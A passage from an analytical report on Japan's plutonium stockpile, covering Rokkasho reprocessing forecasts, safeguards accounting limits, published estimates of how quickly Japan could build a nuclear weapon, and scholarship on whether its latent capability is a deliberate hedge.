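Takahama's consumption reduces the stock in 2026 and slightly more than offsets Rokkasho's first plutonium in 2027. The utilities plan to load no MOX fuel in 2028, so all the plutonium Rokkasho recovers that year adds to the stock. Recovery drops in 2029 because JNFL will be replacing one of its glass furnaces.

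Under this forecast, the stock would stay below the ceiling set in 2018 but end fiscal 2028 about 0.6 tonnes above its present level, which does not fit the policy of reduction. The commission accepts that the stock will rise but calls the rise temporary. It explains that plutonium recovered at Rokkasho takes about four years to become fuel and reach a power station, and counts as stock until a reactor irradiates it. It stresses that the recovery figures are maximums, and it has asked the utilities to plan further ahead and show how the stock will eventually fall.

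The utilities estimate that Rokkasho would recover 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at its full capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*). With a four-year wait between separation and use, about 26 tonnes would always be awaiting use, even if reactors eventually burned all of it. The four reactors that can now use MOX would take only 2.1 tonnes a year. Japan would need twelve or thirteen such reactors to keep up with the plant, even without burning any of the plutonium it already has in Europe.

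The government can limit how much plutonium the plant recovers. The Nuclear Reprocessing and Decommissioning Facilitation Organization (NuRO), which commissions the reprocessing on the utilities' behalf, must consider supply and demand when it sets the amount, and the economy minister must approve its plan. If NuRO and the minister limited recovery to what reactors could soon burn, the 2018 policy would work. But NuRO's revised plan for fiscal 2026 to 2028 adopts the amounts that JNFL considers technically achievable, including 1.4 tonnes of plutonium in a year when no reactor is due to use any.

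So far, Rokkasho's delays have done more to limit the stockpile than this control has. If the plant started a year late and the other plans stayed the same, the stock would fall to about 43.0 tonnes in fiscal 2027 and rise to about 43.6 tonnes a year later, still below today's level. JNFL does not expect the plant to reach full capacity until around fiscal 2032, which leaves time to license more reactors for MOX or choose a lower output.

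### Accounting for plutonium in a working plant

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies and check their serial numbers. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is harder to account for because it is in solutions and powders that flow through pipes and tanks, stick to equipment and have to be measured by sampling. Safeguards specialists call such plants bulk-handling facilities. The operator records what enters and leaves, calculates how much plutonium should be present, and periodically measures how much is. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and it does not necessarily mean that any plutonium has gone missing. Japan's reprocessing plants processed nothing in 2025, but their operators still measured 3.2 kilograms less plutonium than their records showed.

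The difficulty grows with the amount of plutonium passing through the plant. If spent fuel is 0.8 per cent plutonium, 800 tonnes of it contain 6.4 tonnes of plutonium. A common assumption is that a reprocessing plant's measurement error is 1 per cent, which on a year's output is 64 kilograms, or 8 significant quantities.

Inspectors can reliably detect a loss only if it is well above the ordinary error. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss, with no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 times the standard error. If the 64 kilograms is the standard error, that comes to 211 kilograms, or 26 significant quantities, whereas the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one.

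In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against plutonium fuel, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that accounting alone could not meet the IAEA's goal at a large reprocessing plant. Construction began at Rokkasho three years later.

One response is to balance the plutonium accounts more often. A month's output at full capacity would be about 533 kilograms of plutonium, with an error of 5.3 kilograms, so inspectors could detect a loss of about 17.5 kilograms in a single month. That is a great improvement but still more than two significant quantities. Monthly accounting helps less against someone who takes a little every month. If each month's errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the error over a year is about 18.5 kilograms. But if the same badly calibrated instrument causes them all, they add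 up to 64 kilograms again.

The IAEA therefore supplements accounting with safeguards equipment, which it worked with Japan to build into Rokkasho during construction. Cameras and seals cover the routes by which plutonium could leave, radiation detectors check what passes through, and instruments measure the level and density of liquid in important tanks. Inspectors have a laboratory on the site and stay there around the clock when the plant is running. To remove plutonium secretly, the operator would have to both hide the loss in the accounts and get the material past this equipment.

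These measures answer much of Miller's critique by giving inspectors other ways to notice a diversion, but they do not make the measurements good enough. Nobody can express the resulting confidence in kilograms. How much the measures add depends on whether the operator could have interfered with the equipment or misled inspectors about the plant's layout. Inspectors cannot take the state's cooperation for granted, because the state is the suspected party in this exercise.

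For 2025, the IAEA found no sign that Japan had diverted declared nuclear material or had undeclared material or activities. It therefore drew its "broader conclusion" that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. This is good evidence about the existing stock but weaker evidence about how safeguards would perform at Rokkasho in full operation, because the plant separated no plutonium that year. JNFL's first years should be easier to check than later ones, because a 1 per cent error would be about 6 kilograms in fiscal 2027, less than one significant quantity, compared with 32 kilograms in 2030. JNFL staff are taking part in the NRA's discussions on strengthening its safeguards organisation before the plant opens, according to the economy ministry's minutes of a June 2026 meeting.

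Better accounting would not stop a government from ending the inspections and openly taking the plutonium, the possibility that worried Carter's officials about Tokai.

### Why Japan still wants the plant

The first official argument for reprocessing is that removing the uranium and plutonium from spent fuel leaves less highly radioactive material to bury. NUMO (2026), the organisation responsible for building Japan's underground repository, tells public meetings that the plan is to reprocess the fuel, vitrify the waste and bury the canisters in deep rock. Japan already has waste equivalent to about 27,000 canisters, and the repository is to hold more than 40,000. The government also wants the recovered material as fuel, because Japan imports nearly all its energy. In its current energy plan, it calls finishing Rokkasho and the MOX plant a task that Japan must achieve (Agency for Natural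 Resources and Energy, 2025).

The fuel argument is much weaker without breeders. Ordinary reactors can replace some fresh uranium with MOX, but the large savings planners once expected depended on breeders like Monju. Using MOX also produces spent MOX fuel, which Rokkasho will not reprocess. Kansai Electric plans to send some to France for a reprocessing trial from fiscal 2027. Until somebody reprocesses it on a large scale, Japan will have to store it and may eventually have to bury it, in addition to the glass canisters.

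Reprocessing also costs more than burying spent fuel directly. In 2011, a subcommittee of the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that reprocessing all the fuel would roughly double the cost of the fuel cycle per unit of electricity. The cost of Rokkasho has risen since. NuRO attributed one increase partly to safety work and to maintaining the unfinished plant for longer (IPFM, *Rokkasho costs rise again*, 2025). Supporters can fairly reply that the money already spent on construction is gone either way, but JNFL would still have to pay to run the plant for decades and then dismantle it, and running it would leave far more contaminated equipment to dismantle.

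The need to store spent fuel better explains why the project survives. Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026) reports that Japan is running out of space for it as reactors restart. Asaishi (2026), who leads a group of plaintiffs trying to stop the fuel-cycle project, says storage is 79 per cent full. He argues that the utilities came to Rokkasho to find a place for their waste, including waste returning from Europe, while Aomori wanted a replacement for a failed industrial development. By his account, they chose the site for political reasons and justified its suitability afterwards. He has an interest in the argument, but the later agreements support at least part of it. Aomori accepted spent fuel as material for reprocessing, not as waste, and in 1998 JNFL promised that if reprocessing ran into serious difficulty, it would take action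 that could include removing the fuel.

Cancelling the plant could therefore force utilities to take fuel back when some of them have little room for it. Critics usually recommend dry storage, in which thick metal casks hold fuel that has cooled for some years. This is technically simple, and Kansai Electric is seeking local approval to build dry stores at its power stations in Fukui Prefecture. But the company has promised Fukui a credible plan for moving the fuel elsewhere, and Rokkasho is part of that plan. If Rokkasho falls behind again, the company will have to produce a new plan.

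An interim store at Mutsu, also in Aomori, could relieve some of the pressure, but it currently accepts fuel from only two companies. Jiji Press reported in September 2026 that Kansai Electric and Tohoku Electric wanted to use it too, and that the city's mayor had agreed to discussions about sharing it. Governor Miyashita said that the agreement under which Aomori accepted the store had not provided for sharing.

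## How quickly Japan could build a weapon

Published estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon range from overnight to more than five years. Japan has enough plutonium, but analysts disagree about whether its quality is good enough, and their estimates refer to different kinds of weapon.

### Half a century of estimates

In June 1994, amid tension over North Korea's nuclear programme, Prime Minister Tsutomu Hata told reporters that Japan "has the capability to possess nuclear weapons, but has not made them" (The Independent, *Japan admits it can make atomic bomb*). The Foreign Ministry then announced that Japan had no such capability (The Christian Science Monitor, *Japanese premier's talk causes trouble*). A month earlier, Kazuo Aichi, who had just stepped down as defence minister, said in an interview that Japan could possess the weapons "very quickly" but never would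 (Los Angeles Times, *‘We Should Not Possess These Weapons’*, 1994). Neither Hata nor Aichi gave a length of time. When asked in Parliament about plutonium it had exported to Japan, the British government said it had not raised Hata's remark with Tokyo and pointed to Japan's obligations under the NPT (Hansard, 1994).

People usually say Japan could build a weapon in six months. In Arms Control Wonk's *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (2006), Jeffrey Lewis, an American nonproliferation scholar, tried to find the source of that figure. He found a more exact version, 183 days, which various writers attributed to an unnamed Japanese official or politician in a 1995 magazine article. They disagreed about which magazine, and nobody had produced the article. In a follow-up, Arms Control Wonk's *N Minus Six Months* (2007), he traced the idea to the 1970s, when a "Japanese strategic thinker"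 told the writer Richard Halloran that Japan was "N minus six months".

Lewis found only one person, Ariel Levite, who offered evidence for the six-month figure. Levite cited a January 1994 Sunday Times story about a secret British report that Japan had all the parts for a bomb, but the story did not mention six months. Lewis concluded that the figure was a rough guess that made experts sound knowledgeable. Levite also co-wrote the 2026 Carnegie essay, so its estimate of a few months may be partly based on the older figure.

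The most detailed estimate comes from an internal government paper that the conservative newspaper Sankei Shimbun disclosed on 25 December 2006, two months after North Korea's first nuclear test. Its experts thought Japan would need at least three to five years, 200 to 300 billion yen ($1.7 to 2.5 billion) and hundreds of engineers just to build a prototype of a small warhead, according to AFP's *Japan Needs Three To Five Years To Build Nukes* (2006). The Jerusalem Post's *Japan looked into developing nuclear warhead* reported that the government's chief spokesman denied the paper existed. The estimate is still plausible, because American intelligence analysts in 1967 also predicted that a missile warhead would take Japan three to five years, and Lewis found that both estimates rested on the same arguments.

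Some estimates were meant to influence another government. In June 2016, US Vice President Joe Biden said he had warned China's president, Xi Jinping, that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" (The Japan Times, 2016). He wanted Xi to put pressure on North Korea, and a short timeline made the warning stronger. China also has a reason to prefer short estimates. Its foreign ministry claimed in a position paper for the UN that Japan's plutonium would allow a "nuclear breakout" within a short period, according to bne IntelliNews' *Asia's nuclear arms race stops being hypothetical*.

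In August 2025, a senior lawmaker close to Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, said Japan could build a weapon in as little as six months (Reuters, *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable*, 2025). In the same article, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, said Japan could build a device small enough for a missile within a couple of years. In December, Nishida (2025) concluded in *The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan* that building a credible nuclear force would take far longer than making bombs.

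| Estimate | Time | End product and delivery | Material | Secrecy and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halloran's source, 1976 | Six months | A weapon; delivery not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hata, 1994 | None given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Government paper, 2006 | At least 3–5 years | Prototype of a small warhead, without a missile | New plutonium from a purpose-built reactor | Not reported |
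| Biden, 2016 | "Virtually overnight" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lawmaker close to Ishiba, 2025 | As little as six months | A weapon; delivery not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kavanagh, 2025 | A couple of years | A device small enough for a missile | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nishida, 2025 | Far longer than making bombs | Several types of weapon able to survive an attack | New weapons material | Inspectors would probably notice; Japan would have to leave the NPT to test |
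| Levite and Dalton, 2026 | "Within a matter of months" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The people who gave the shortest estimates did not state their assumptions. Their figures make most sense for a single crude device, made from plutonium Japan already has, with no test and no missile to carry it. The 2006 experts assumed that Japan would first have to make better plutonium and that it would build a small warhead. Both groups could be right, because they were estimating different projects. Lewis points out that a commentator can assume someone will simply take some reactor fuel, whereas an official proposing to spend billions would want to do the job properly.

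Biden's estimate is too short even for a crude device, unless Japan had secretly prepared one. Building one that quickly would also violate the NPT, because lawful withdrawal takes three months.

South Korea gives a rough idea of how much time Japan's plutonium saves. It has 26 power reactors and its own ballistic missiles, but no plant to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. A Korean researcher told Reuters that building a weapon there would take four to five years, even with an all-out national effort.

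### Whether power-station plutonium would do

Nearly all of Japan's plutonium is reactor-grade, meaning it comes from ordinary power reactors. It contains a different mix of isotopes from the weapons-grade plutonium that the nuclear powers make for their arsenals. Weapons designers prefer weapons-grade plutonium, so whether they could use reactor-grade instead matters a great deal for Japan.

The US Department of Energy said in a 1997 assessment of what to do with surplus plutonium that both beginners and experienced nuclear powers could use reactor-grade plutonium in weapons. American officials had told Japan much the same during the Tokai dispute twenty years earlier. The United States has said that it tested a device containing reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, although analysts dispute whether the material would count as reactor-grade today. The IAEA uses the same significant quantity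 for reactor-grade and weapon-grade plutonium.

People in Japan's nuclear industry have long replied that reactor-grade plutonium is impractical for weapons and that no country has based an arsenal on it. The 2006 paper went further, according to the summary reproduced in Lewis (2006), *The Sankei Article on Japanese Nukes*. It called it impossible to get material for a weapon by reprocessing fuel from Japan's power reactors, and unrealistic to expand the enrichment plant for the purpose. It considered plutonium from a graphite-moderated reactor the quickest route. Japan's only power reactor of that kind, imported from Britain, closed in 1998, so Japan would have to build another.

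The industry has an obvious interest in the public believing that its plutonium is harmless, but the reply reasonably describes what a government with time and money would choose. It does not contradict the Department of Energy, which was addressing whether a weapon is possible. The claim that making a weapon from this plutonium is impossible does contradict the department, which is the better authority because it builds American nuclear weapons. A Japanese government in a hurry could therefore probably skip the new reactor, though the weapon would be somewhat worse. That might explain much of the difference between the 2006 estimate and the shorter ones.

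Japan once had material to which this dispute did not apply. The Fast Critical Assembly at Tokai, a research facility for fast-reactor physics, held several hundred kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade. At a nuclear security summit in March 2014, Japan agreed to send all of it to the United States, and the two governments announced in April 2016 that the transfer was complete. The amount was tiny beside Japan's total stock, but a weapons programme would probably have used this material first, because it was in Japan, held by a state body, and more suitable than anything the utilities owned. The decision later in 2016 to scrap the Monju breeder reactor removed a possible replacement, because Monju would also have produced weapons-grade plutonium.

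### What Japan has and what it lacks

Japan has a long-established civil nuclear industry, a sophisticated defence industry and a space programme with solid-fuel rockets, which experts told Reuters would let it build ballistic missiles. It also has powerful computers, which could help engineers model a design. Japan had far less to work with when the Cabinet Research Office's group studied the question in 1968. But turning a satellite launcher into a missile that carries a warhead would take further work. In 2003 two researchers at the Stimson Center in Washington, Jeffrey Thompson and Benjamin Self, still judged Japan "far" from a nuclear weapons capability, partly because they thought it would struggle to develop a feasible delivery system.

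Japan also has no known organisation for designing nuclear weapons. It could recruit engineers from industry, but none of them is known to have done this work, so they would have to learn it. Japan also lacks a suitable test site because it is so densely populated. It could skip testing, as the short timeline estimates seem to assume, but it would then have to persuade its adversaries that an untested weapon worked.

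A secret programme would be hard to sustain. Making new weapons material and preparing a test would take a long time, and Nishida thinks the IAEA would be highly likely to notice. Mark Fitzpatrick's *Asia's Latent Nuclear Powers* (2016), a book on Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, adds that democracy and a free press make it harder to build a bomb in secret. Fitzpatrick was not predicting that any of the three would try, according to VCDNP (2016), a research centre in Vienna where he discussed the book.

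Once other countries knew Japan was building a weapon, it could face UN sanctions and lose the imported fuel for its power stations. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, China could use the time before Japan had a working weapon to sanction Japanese companies, try to divide the Japanese public or mass forces near the disputed Senkaku Islands, and a pre-emptive attack would remain possible.

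The first few weapons might make the danger worse. Nishida expects an initial force to be small and primitive enough for an enemy to destroy in a first strike. To deter such a strike, Japan would have to threaten to use its weapons early, and he doubts that the only country to have suffered atomic attack could make that threat believable. A force that could survive a first strike would need several types of weapon, and Japan would have to pay for them on top of conventional defence. The 2006 estimate of about $2 billion covered only a prototype, yet a candidate in the July 2025 upper house election said that nuclear armament was cheap.

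Even a survivable force might not be enough. Nobumasa Akiyama, a Japanese specialist in nuclear policy, argues that nuclear weapons would not serve Japan's interests unless Japan had a credible theory of how to prevail against China (interview summarised in Hitotsubashi University's *Could Japan Become a Nuclear Power?*, 2025).

Nishida accepts that the long timeline can also be a reason to start early, since a government that waited for the American guarantee to fail would be unprotected for years. But he thinks Japan could not safely start without American approval, because if Washington objected, Japan might lose its existing protection long before it had a replacement. He therefore recommends strengthening the alliance and acquiring long-range conventional missiles for now.

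### Who could stop or slow a programme

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thinks the hardest part for Japan would be deciding to build a weapon. In *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), he argues that too many people and organisations in Japan, which he calls veto players, can block a major change in nuclear policy.

The system was meant to be simpler. Yasuhiro Nakasone, the politician who did most to found the nuclear programme in the 1950s, wanted the prime minister to control it. Hymans believes one purpose was to let a future prime minister switch quickly to weapons. Instead, others acquired a say:

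- **The Atomic Energy Commission** has a legal duty to promote peaceful uses. Hiromi Arisawa, who served on it for seventeen years, said in 1972 that people had repeatedly asked him to permit basic research on making an atomic bomb, and that he always refused.
- **The utilities** forced the commission to accept private ownership of spent fuel and plutonium in 1968.
- **The economy ministry** took over the licensing of power reactors in 1978. It wants plutonium as fuel and has foreign trade to protect.
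- **Prefectural governors** became an obstacle in the 1990s, as local opposition grew. An operator needs a safety agreement with the governor, and overriding a refusal would take a new law.
- **The equipment manufacturers** had become exporters by the late 2000s, and a Japanese bomb would have endangered their foreign sales.

Hymans calculates that at the end of 2009 only about 2 tonnes of Japan's plutonium, roughly 5 per cent, was both in the country and owned by a state body. The prime minister did not control even that, because three of the body's nine directors came from the utilities. Hymans concludes that Japan could not change course quickly or secretly, and that foreign governments, opposition parties and financial markets would have ample time to react. As evidence that prime ministers are weak in nuclear policy, he cites Naoto Kan's call in July 2011 for Japan to give up nuclear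 power, which the other veto players defeated within hours.

This explains very well why Japan's civil nuclear policy hardly changes, but it is less convincing about an emergency. Private companies own the plutonium, but a Diet majority frightened enough to want a bomb could pass a law to take it. Hymans points out that North Korea's tests and the Fukushima accident did not shake the policy, but neither took away American protection, and losing that protection is the shock most likely to make Japan consider arming.

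Hymans names Llewelyn Hughes as one of the scholars who had already thought that political reforms were clearing the way for a future prime minister to choose the bomb. Hymans replied that the reforms had added veto players. Since then, power has moved further towards the prime minister. Shinzo Abe's government created a National Security Council in 2013, passed a stricter official secrets law the same year, and gave the cabinet more control over senior civil service appointments in 2014. A prime minister can now make a decision with a smaller group and more easily keep it secret.

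Some of the veto players are weaker too. In 2012 the state took a controlling stake in Tokyo Electric, one of the main owners of Japan's plutonium in Europe, although Hymans called the threat to nationalise utilities after Fukushima "basically empty". The manufacturers have largely failed to export reactors as they had hoped, so they have one less reason to oppose a bomb. The Diet also added national security to the aims of the Atomic Energy Basic Act in 2012, as Samuels and Schoff note, but the Act still limits nuclear energy to peaceful purposes.

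The reforms did much less to help a government carry out a decision. The new nuclear regulator is another body that can delay what the cabinet wants, as it has at Rokkasho. In 2020 Abe's government gave up on building Aegis Ashore, a land-based missile defence system, which Nishida blames on failed negotiations with local governments. The project failed even though it was purely defensive and had the support of an unusually strong prime minister, who had created his security council seven years earlier. Sites for making, testing and basing nuclear weapons would be much harder to obtain. Hymans's argument therefore still applies to a nuclear force, which would need new sites and years of local consent, but much less to a single device that a frightened government made from plutonium already in Japan.

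## Whether the latent capability is a deliberate hedge and what it has bought

Some scholars think Japan has deliberately kept the option of building a bomb. Others see the capability as a by-product of nuclear power, or stress that Japan has good reasons not to want a bomb. These explanations overlap more than the debate suggests.

### The case for a deliberate hedge

In the 1960s many people expected dozens of countries to build nuclear weapons. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), asked why this had not happened, and mainly credited the political climate the United States had created. He also found that some governments had stopped partway, neither pursuing the bomb nor giving up the ability to build it. He considered Japan the most prominent example of this hedging.

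Samuels and Schoff, two American specialists on Japan, agree with him in their 2013 study *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*. They think Japan hedges in two ways. It repeatedly gets Washington to confirm that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend Japan, and it maintains the foundations of a weapons programme in case that promise fails.

The best evidence for a deliberate hedge is a 1971 memorandum by Takuya Kubo, head of the Defence Agency's policy bureau. Kubo thought nuclear weapons had little military value for such a small and crowded country, and doubted that adversaries would believe Japan would use them. But he recommended that Japan develop the ability to build a considerable nuclear force at any time. This capability was meant to influence the United States more than Japan's enemies, because the United States would worry about proliferation and want to keep the security treaty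 and its nuclear guarantee.

Kubo's ideas about a small defence force became the core of Japan's first National Defence Programme Outline in 1976. The outline also said Japan would depend on American nuclear deterrence, but this does not show that the government had adopted his advice about a latent capability.

Politicians were more open about the weapons option after the Fukushima accident, when the nuclear industry faced closure. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister, said Japan should keep its commercial reactors because they would let it produce a warhead quickly. Satoshi Morimoto, who was defence minister in 2012, called nuclear power the basis of a "latent deterrent". The Yomiuri Shimbun, a conservative newspaper, argued in 2011 that the plants served as a potential deterrent. So influential people valued the option, but they were trying to save the industry, and their arguments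 are weak evidence of why Japan had created that option decades earlier.

The 2012 change to the Atomic Energy Basic Act is weaker evidence still. It lists national security among the reasons for ensuring nuclear safety, which could mean no more than protecting reactors from attack. The government said the wording was compatible with peaceful use. Samuels and Schoff think it arguably made the law less clear.

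Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) gives Japan's position a more precise name, "insurance hedging". Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book, explains how Narang sorts states that keep the option open:

- A technical hedger faces no acute threat and simply develops useful technology.
- An insurance hedger faces a threat but has a great power's formal protection, and would arm if a particular event, such as the loss of that protection, occurred.
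- A hard hedger has no such protector and has not yet formed a domestic consensus for building the bomb.

Narang writes that Japan told Washington it would build nuclear weapons if it lacked an unequivocal American guarantee, and that Washington understood this. That goes well beyond what Satō told McNamara in 1965, when he said he had no interest in a Japanese bomb. Narang's theory predicts insurance hedging for any state that faces a serious threat and has a formal protector. Japan's situation alone therefore puts it in the category, and only the historical record can show whether its governments followed the strategy.

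### The case for a by-product

Japan's latent capability can be explained as a by-product, without any military motive. Utilities ordered the plutonium for breeder reactors, and the shortage of storage and the promises to Aomori kept Rokkasho going after the breeders failed. Kurosaki found that nobody coordinated the programme well enough to develop the capability deliberately, which supports this explanation.

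Hedging is deliberate, so the most informative decisions are the ones where keeping the weapons option conflicted with another interest. Japan has chosen the other interest several times. In 2006 it discontinued the M-V, a solid-fuel space rocket, because of its cost, although some Diet members wanted to keep the technology for its potential military use. It later developed a successor, Epsilon. In 2014 Japan also agreed to send the United States the plutonium and highly enriched uranium at Tokai, including the material most suitable for a weapon.

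The government also does not seem to have organised the expertise Japan has. Samuels and Schoff note that Japanese researchers excel in several fields a bomb designer would need, such as high-speed X-ray imaging and the physics of shock waves in heavy metals. These researchers present their work at conferences that American, Russian and Chinese weapons scientists also attend. But the research has many civilian uses, and the researchers are far removed from Japan's defence planners. Japan also seems to lack deep experience working with plutonium metal. A government that wanted to be able to build a weapon quickly would probably have tried harder to close these gaps.

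This is good evidence against preparation for a rapid breakout, but weaker evidence against the kind of hedge Kubo proposed, which only required the Americans to think that Japan could arm itself. Japan's reactors, rockets and general technical competence might be enough to convince them.

### The case for restraint

Other scholars focus on why Japan has not built nuclear weapons. Etel Solingen, in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), argues that leaders whose political survival depends on trade and foreign investment have good reason to avoid them. This fits the LDP, which presided over decades of export-led growth under American protection. Maria Rost Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), gives more weight to the international norm against nuclear weapons that the NPT helped create.

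The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also made a Japanese bomb harder for politicians to defend. Their national federation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. Some Japanese defence experts say the domestic argument over nuclear weapons was never again as intense after Japan ratified the NPT, because it had made a commitment.

Anti-nuclear conviction is easier to show among Japan's public than among its leaders. Samuels and Schoff report that several postwar prime ministers, including Shigeru Yoshida and Ikeda, called in private for a Japanese nuclear capability, and that Satō privately called his own three non-nuclear principles "nonsense". In 2013 the government declined to join 74 other countries in declaring that nobody should use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. Signing would have contradicted its reliance on the United States to use them in Japan's defence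 if necessary.

Interest therefore seems a better explanation of the leaders' restraint. But a prime minister who wants a bomb but does not build one because voters would object is still restrained, and public conviction is part of the reason. This explanation does not account for the plutonium. A country that only wanted to reassure its neighbours would have stopped accumulating it long ago.

### The missing evidence

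A utility may order plutonium for its reactors while a defence official sees a military use for it and the prime minister has no wish to build a bomb. It is hard to tell whether any Japanese government kept part of the nuclear programme for its weapons value when it would otherwise have given that part up.

Japan's decision to continue with Rokkasho after scrapping the Monju breeder does not show whether its latent capability is a deliberate hedge, because a government that wanted a weapons option and one that was worried about spent fuel and its promises to Aomori would both have continued.

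More useful evidence would be cabinet records in which ministers discussed the military value of reprocessing, proof that the defence ministry influenced decisions about the fuel cycle, or spending on work with no plausible civil purpose. None of these is public. The 1969 Foreign Ministry paper and Kubo's memorandum show that officials recommended keeping the option, but not that a cabinet paid to keep it.

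To tell whether Japan's latent capability reflects insurance or restraint, we would need to know what Japan would do without American protection. Since gaining the capability, it has not had to decide whether to arm without that protection. Shaw notes Narang's suggestion that Japan might lack the domestic consensus to carry out a threat to arm. If so, Japan might not be able to rely on the capability if American protection ended.

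The evidence best supports the view that Japan's nuclear programme is a civil one that some officials and politicians came to value as insurance, and that they occasionally mentioned this to the Americans. Japan has hedged in that limited sense. The stronger claim, that it built its reprocessing industry to have a weapons option, still lacks evidence.

### Research on whether latency works

A latent capability can influence other governments whatever the reason for building it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of a 2024 book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, uses Japan to illustrate deterrence by delayed attack, the threat that a country could build a bomb during a war and then use it. A long war can leave time to build one. Richard Nixon's first real attempt to exploit nuclear weapons in Vietnam came about four years after American combat troops arrived.

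Fuhrmann also explains why such a threat might fail. The attacker may not think that far ahead, may expect to win or destroy the nuclear plants before the defender finishes a bomb, or may care less about a punishment that comes later. The defender also has to convince the attacker that it will stay unarmed if left alone, because otherwise the defender's capability gives the attacker a reason to strike early.

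Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach had tried to measure the overall effect in 2015. They started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, then searched public records for every enrichment or reprocessing plant on which work began between 1939 and 2012. They found 241 plants documented by at least two independent sources, in 31 countries, fewer countries than Whitlark and Mehta later counted. They then compared this list with records of military disputes and found that countries with a latent capability were less likely to be targets.

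The paper called this evidence preliminary, with good reason. Its analysis treated any country with one operating plant as latent, even if the plant was only a laboratory, so it could not separate the effect of a small capability from that of an industry like Japan's. Countries also do not acquire these plants at random. Rich countries with powerful allies may find it easier to build them, and other states may be less likely to attack such countries whether or not they have a plant.

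Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence." It used a different research design, counted violent disputes, and found no significant link between latency and being the target of one. Latent states were more likely to start disputes and to face American sanctions.

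Here selection may bias the results in the opposite direction. A government that expects trouble has more reason to seek a latent capability, so latency could appear useless even if it prevented some attacks. Sanctions also depend on what Washington thinks a government intends. Washington gave Japan thirty years' advance consent to reprocess, so an average that includes states Washington distrusts is weak evidence of how it treats Japan.

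A state can use its capability to get something from a friendly government as well as to deter an enemy, so bargaining is a separate test. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) examines attempts to win concessions from superpowers by threatening to acquire nuclear weapons, some of which succeeded and many of which failed. In earlier work, Volpe argued that a state needs enough capability to make the threat believable, but not so much that other governments take strong action to stop the state.

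Studying these attempts leaves out governments that never made a threat because they expected it to fail, and those that got what they wanted without making one. Japan may belong partly to the second group. Its leaders have usually only hinted, and historians can easily disagree about whether a hint was a threat.

Fuhrmann (2024) tries to address some of these problems in *Reaping Rewards*, the statistical chapter of his book. He had acknowledged that earlier studies, including his own, might not support causal claims. The chapter examines how gaining a latent nuclear capability affects a country's fatal disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and the number of American troops it hosts, and the book adds twenty case studies. He concludes that latent deterrence sometimes works and sometimes clearly fails.

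Studying what changes when a country becomes latent is an improvement, but governments choose when that happens. A government may build a plant because its relations with other countries are already changing, and those relations may then affect the outcome. Japan is especially hard to study this way because it hosted American troops and had Johnson's nuclear assurance before it could separate plutonium on a large scale. We can therefore learn little about the effect of Japan's latency on its own by comparing the periods before and after.

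### Little sign that it deterred adversaries

*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) describes Japan, Germany and the Netherlands as particularly well placed to benefit from latency. It lists three conditions for success: the state must be able to make fissile material, it must persuade others that it is not determined to arm, and the stakes must be high enough to make its threat believable.

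Japan clearly meets the first condition and largely meets the second, since few foreign observers think it has a secret weapons programme, although China's government has been much more suspicious in public. The third is harder to meet. A threat to build and use a bomb over the uninhabited Senkaku Islands would not be very believable, and China could seize them before Japan had built anything. An invasion of the main islands would be serious enough to make the threat believable, but the United States has promised to fight in that case. Japan's latency would matter most in a major war that the United States had decided to stay out of.

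There is no public evidence that a Chinese or North Korean leader has held back because of what Japan might build. Leaders rarely explain why they did not attack, so this does not prove that latency had no effect. But American bases and nuclear weapons are enough to explain the caution of Japan's neighbours. Japan's latent capability also did not stop North Korea from building its own nuclear arsenal or firing missiles over Japan, though Japan had not threatened to arm in response to either.

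### Better evidence that it influenced Washington

American leaders worried about allies getting the bomb. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists Japan among the countries that considered or began weapons programmes between the 1950s and 1970s, and describes extended deterrence as a tool for preventing such programmes. Japan therefore had something to bargain with. A review of Narang's book (NDU Press, 2024) calls this kind of influence over a more powerful protector "reverse leverage".

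The record of Japanese approaches and American reassurances is long:

| Occasion | What Japan did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| After China's first nuclear test, 1965 | Satō asked for protection and said Japan could build nuclear weapons but had no interest in them | Johnson gave a private assurance |
| Debate on ratifying the NPT, 1975 | Miki sought reassurance to overcome resistance in his party | Ford publicly promised to defend Japan against nuclear attack |
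| North Korea's first nuclear test, 2006 | Foreign Minister Tarō Asō publicly recalled that Japan could go nuclear | Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed the American commitment in Tokyo |
| American nuclear policy review, 2009–10 | Officials reportedly handed over a list of qualities they wanted in American nuclear forces | Washington consulted Japan but retired a missile Japan was worried about losing |
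| North Korea's nuclear test, 2013 | Abe asked for confirmation of the nuclear umbrella | President Barack Obama reaffirmed it |

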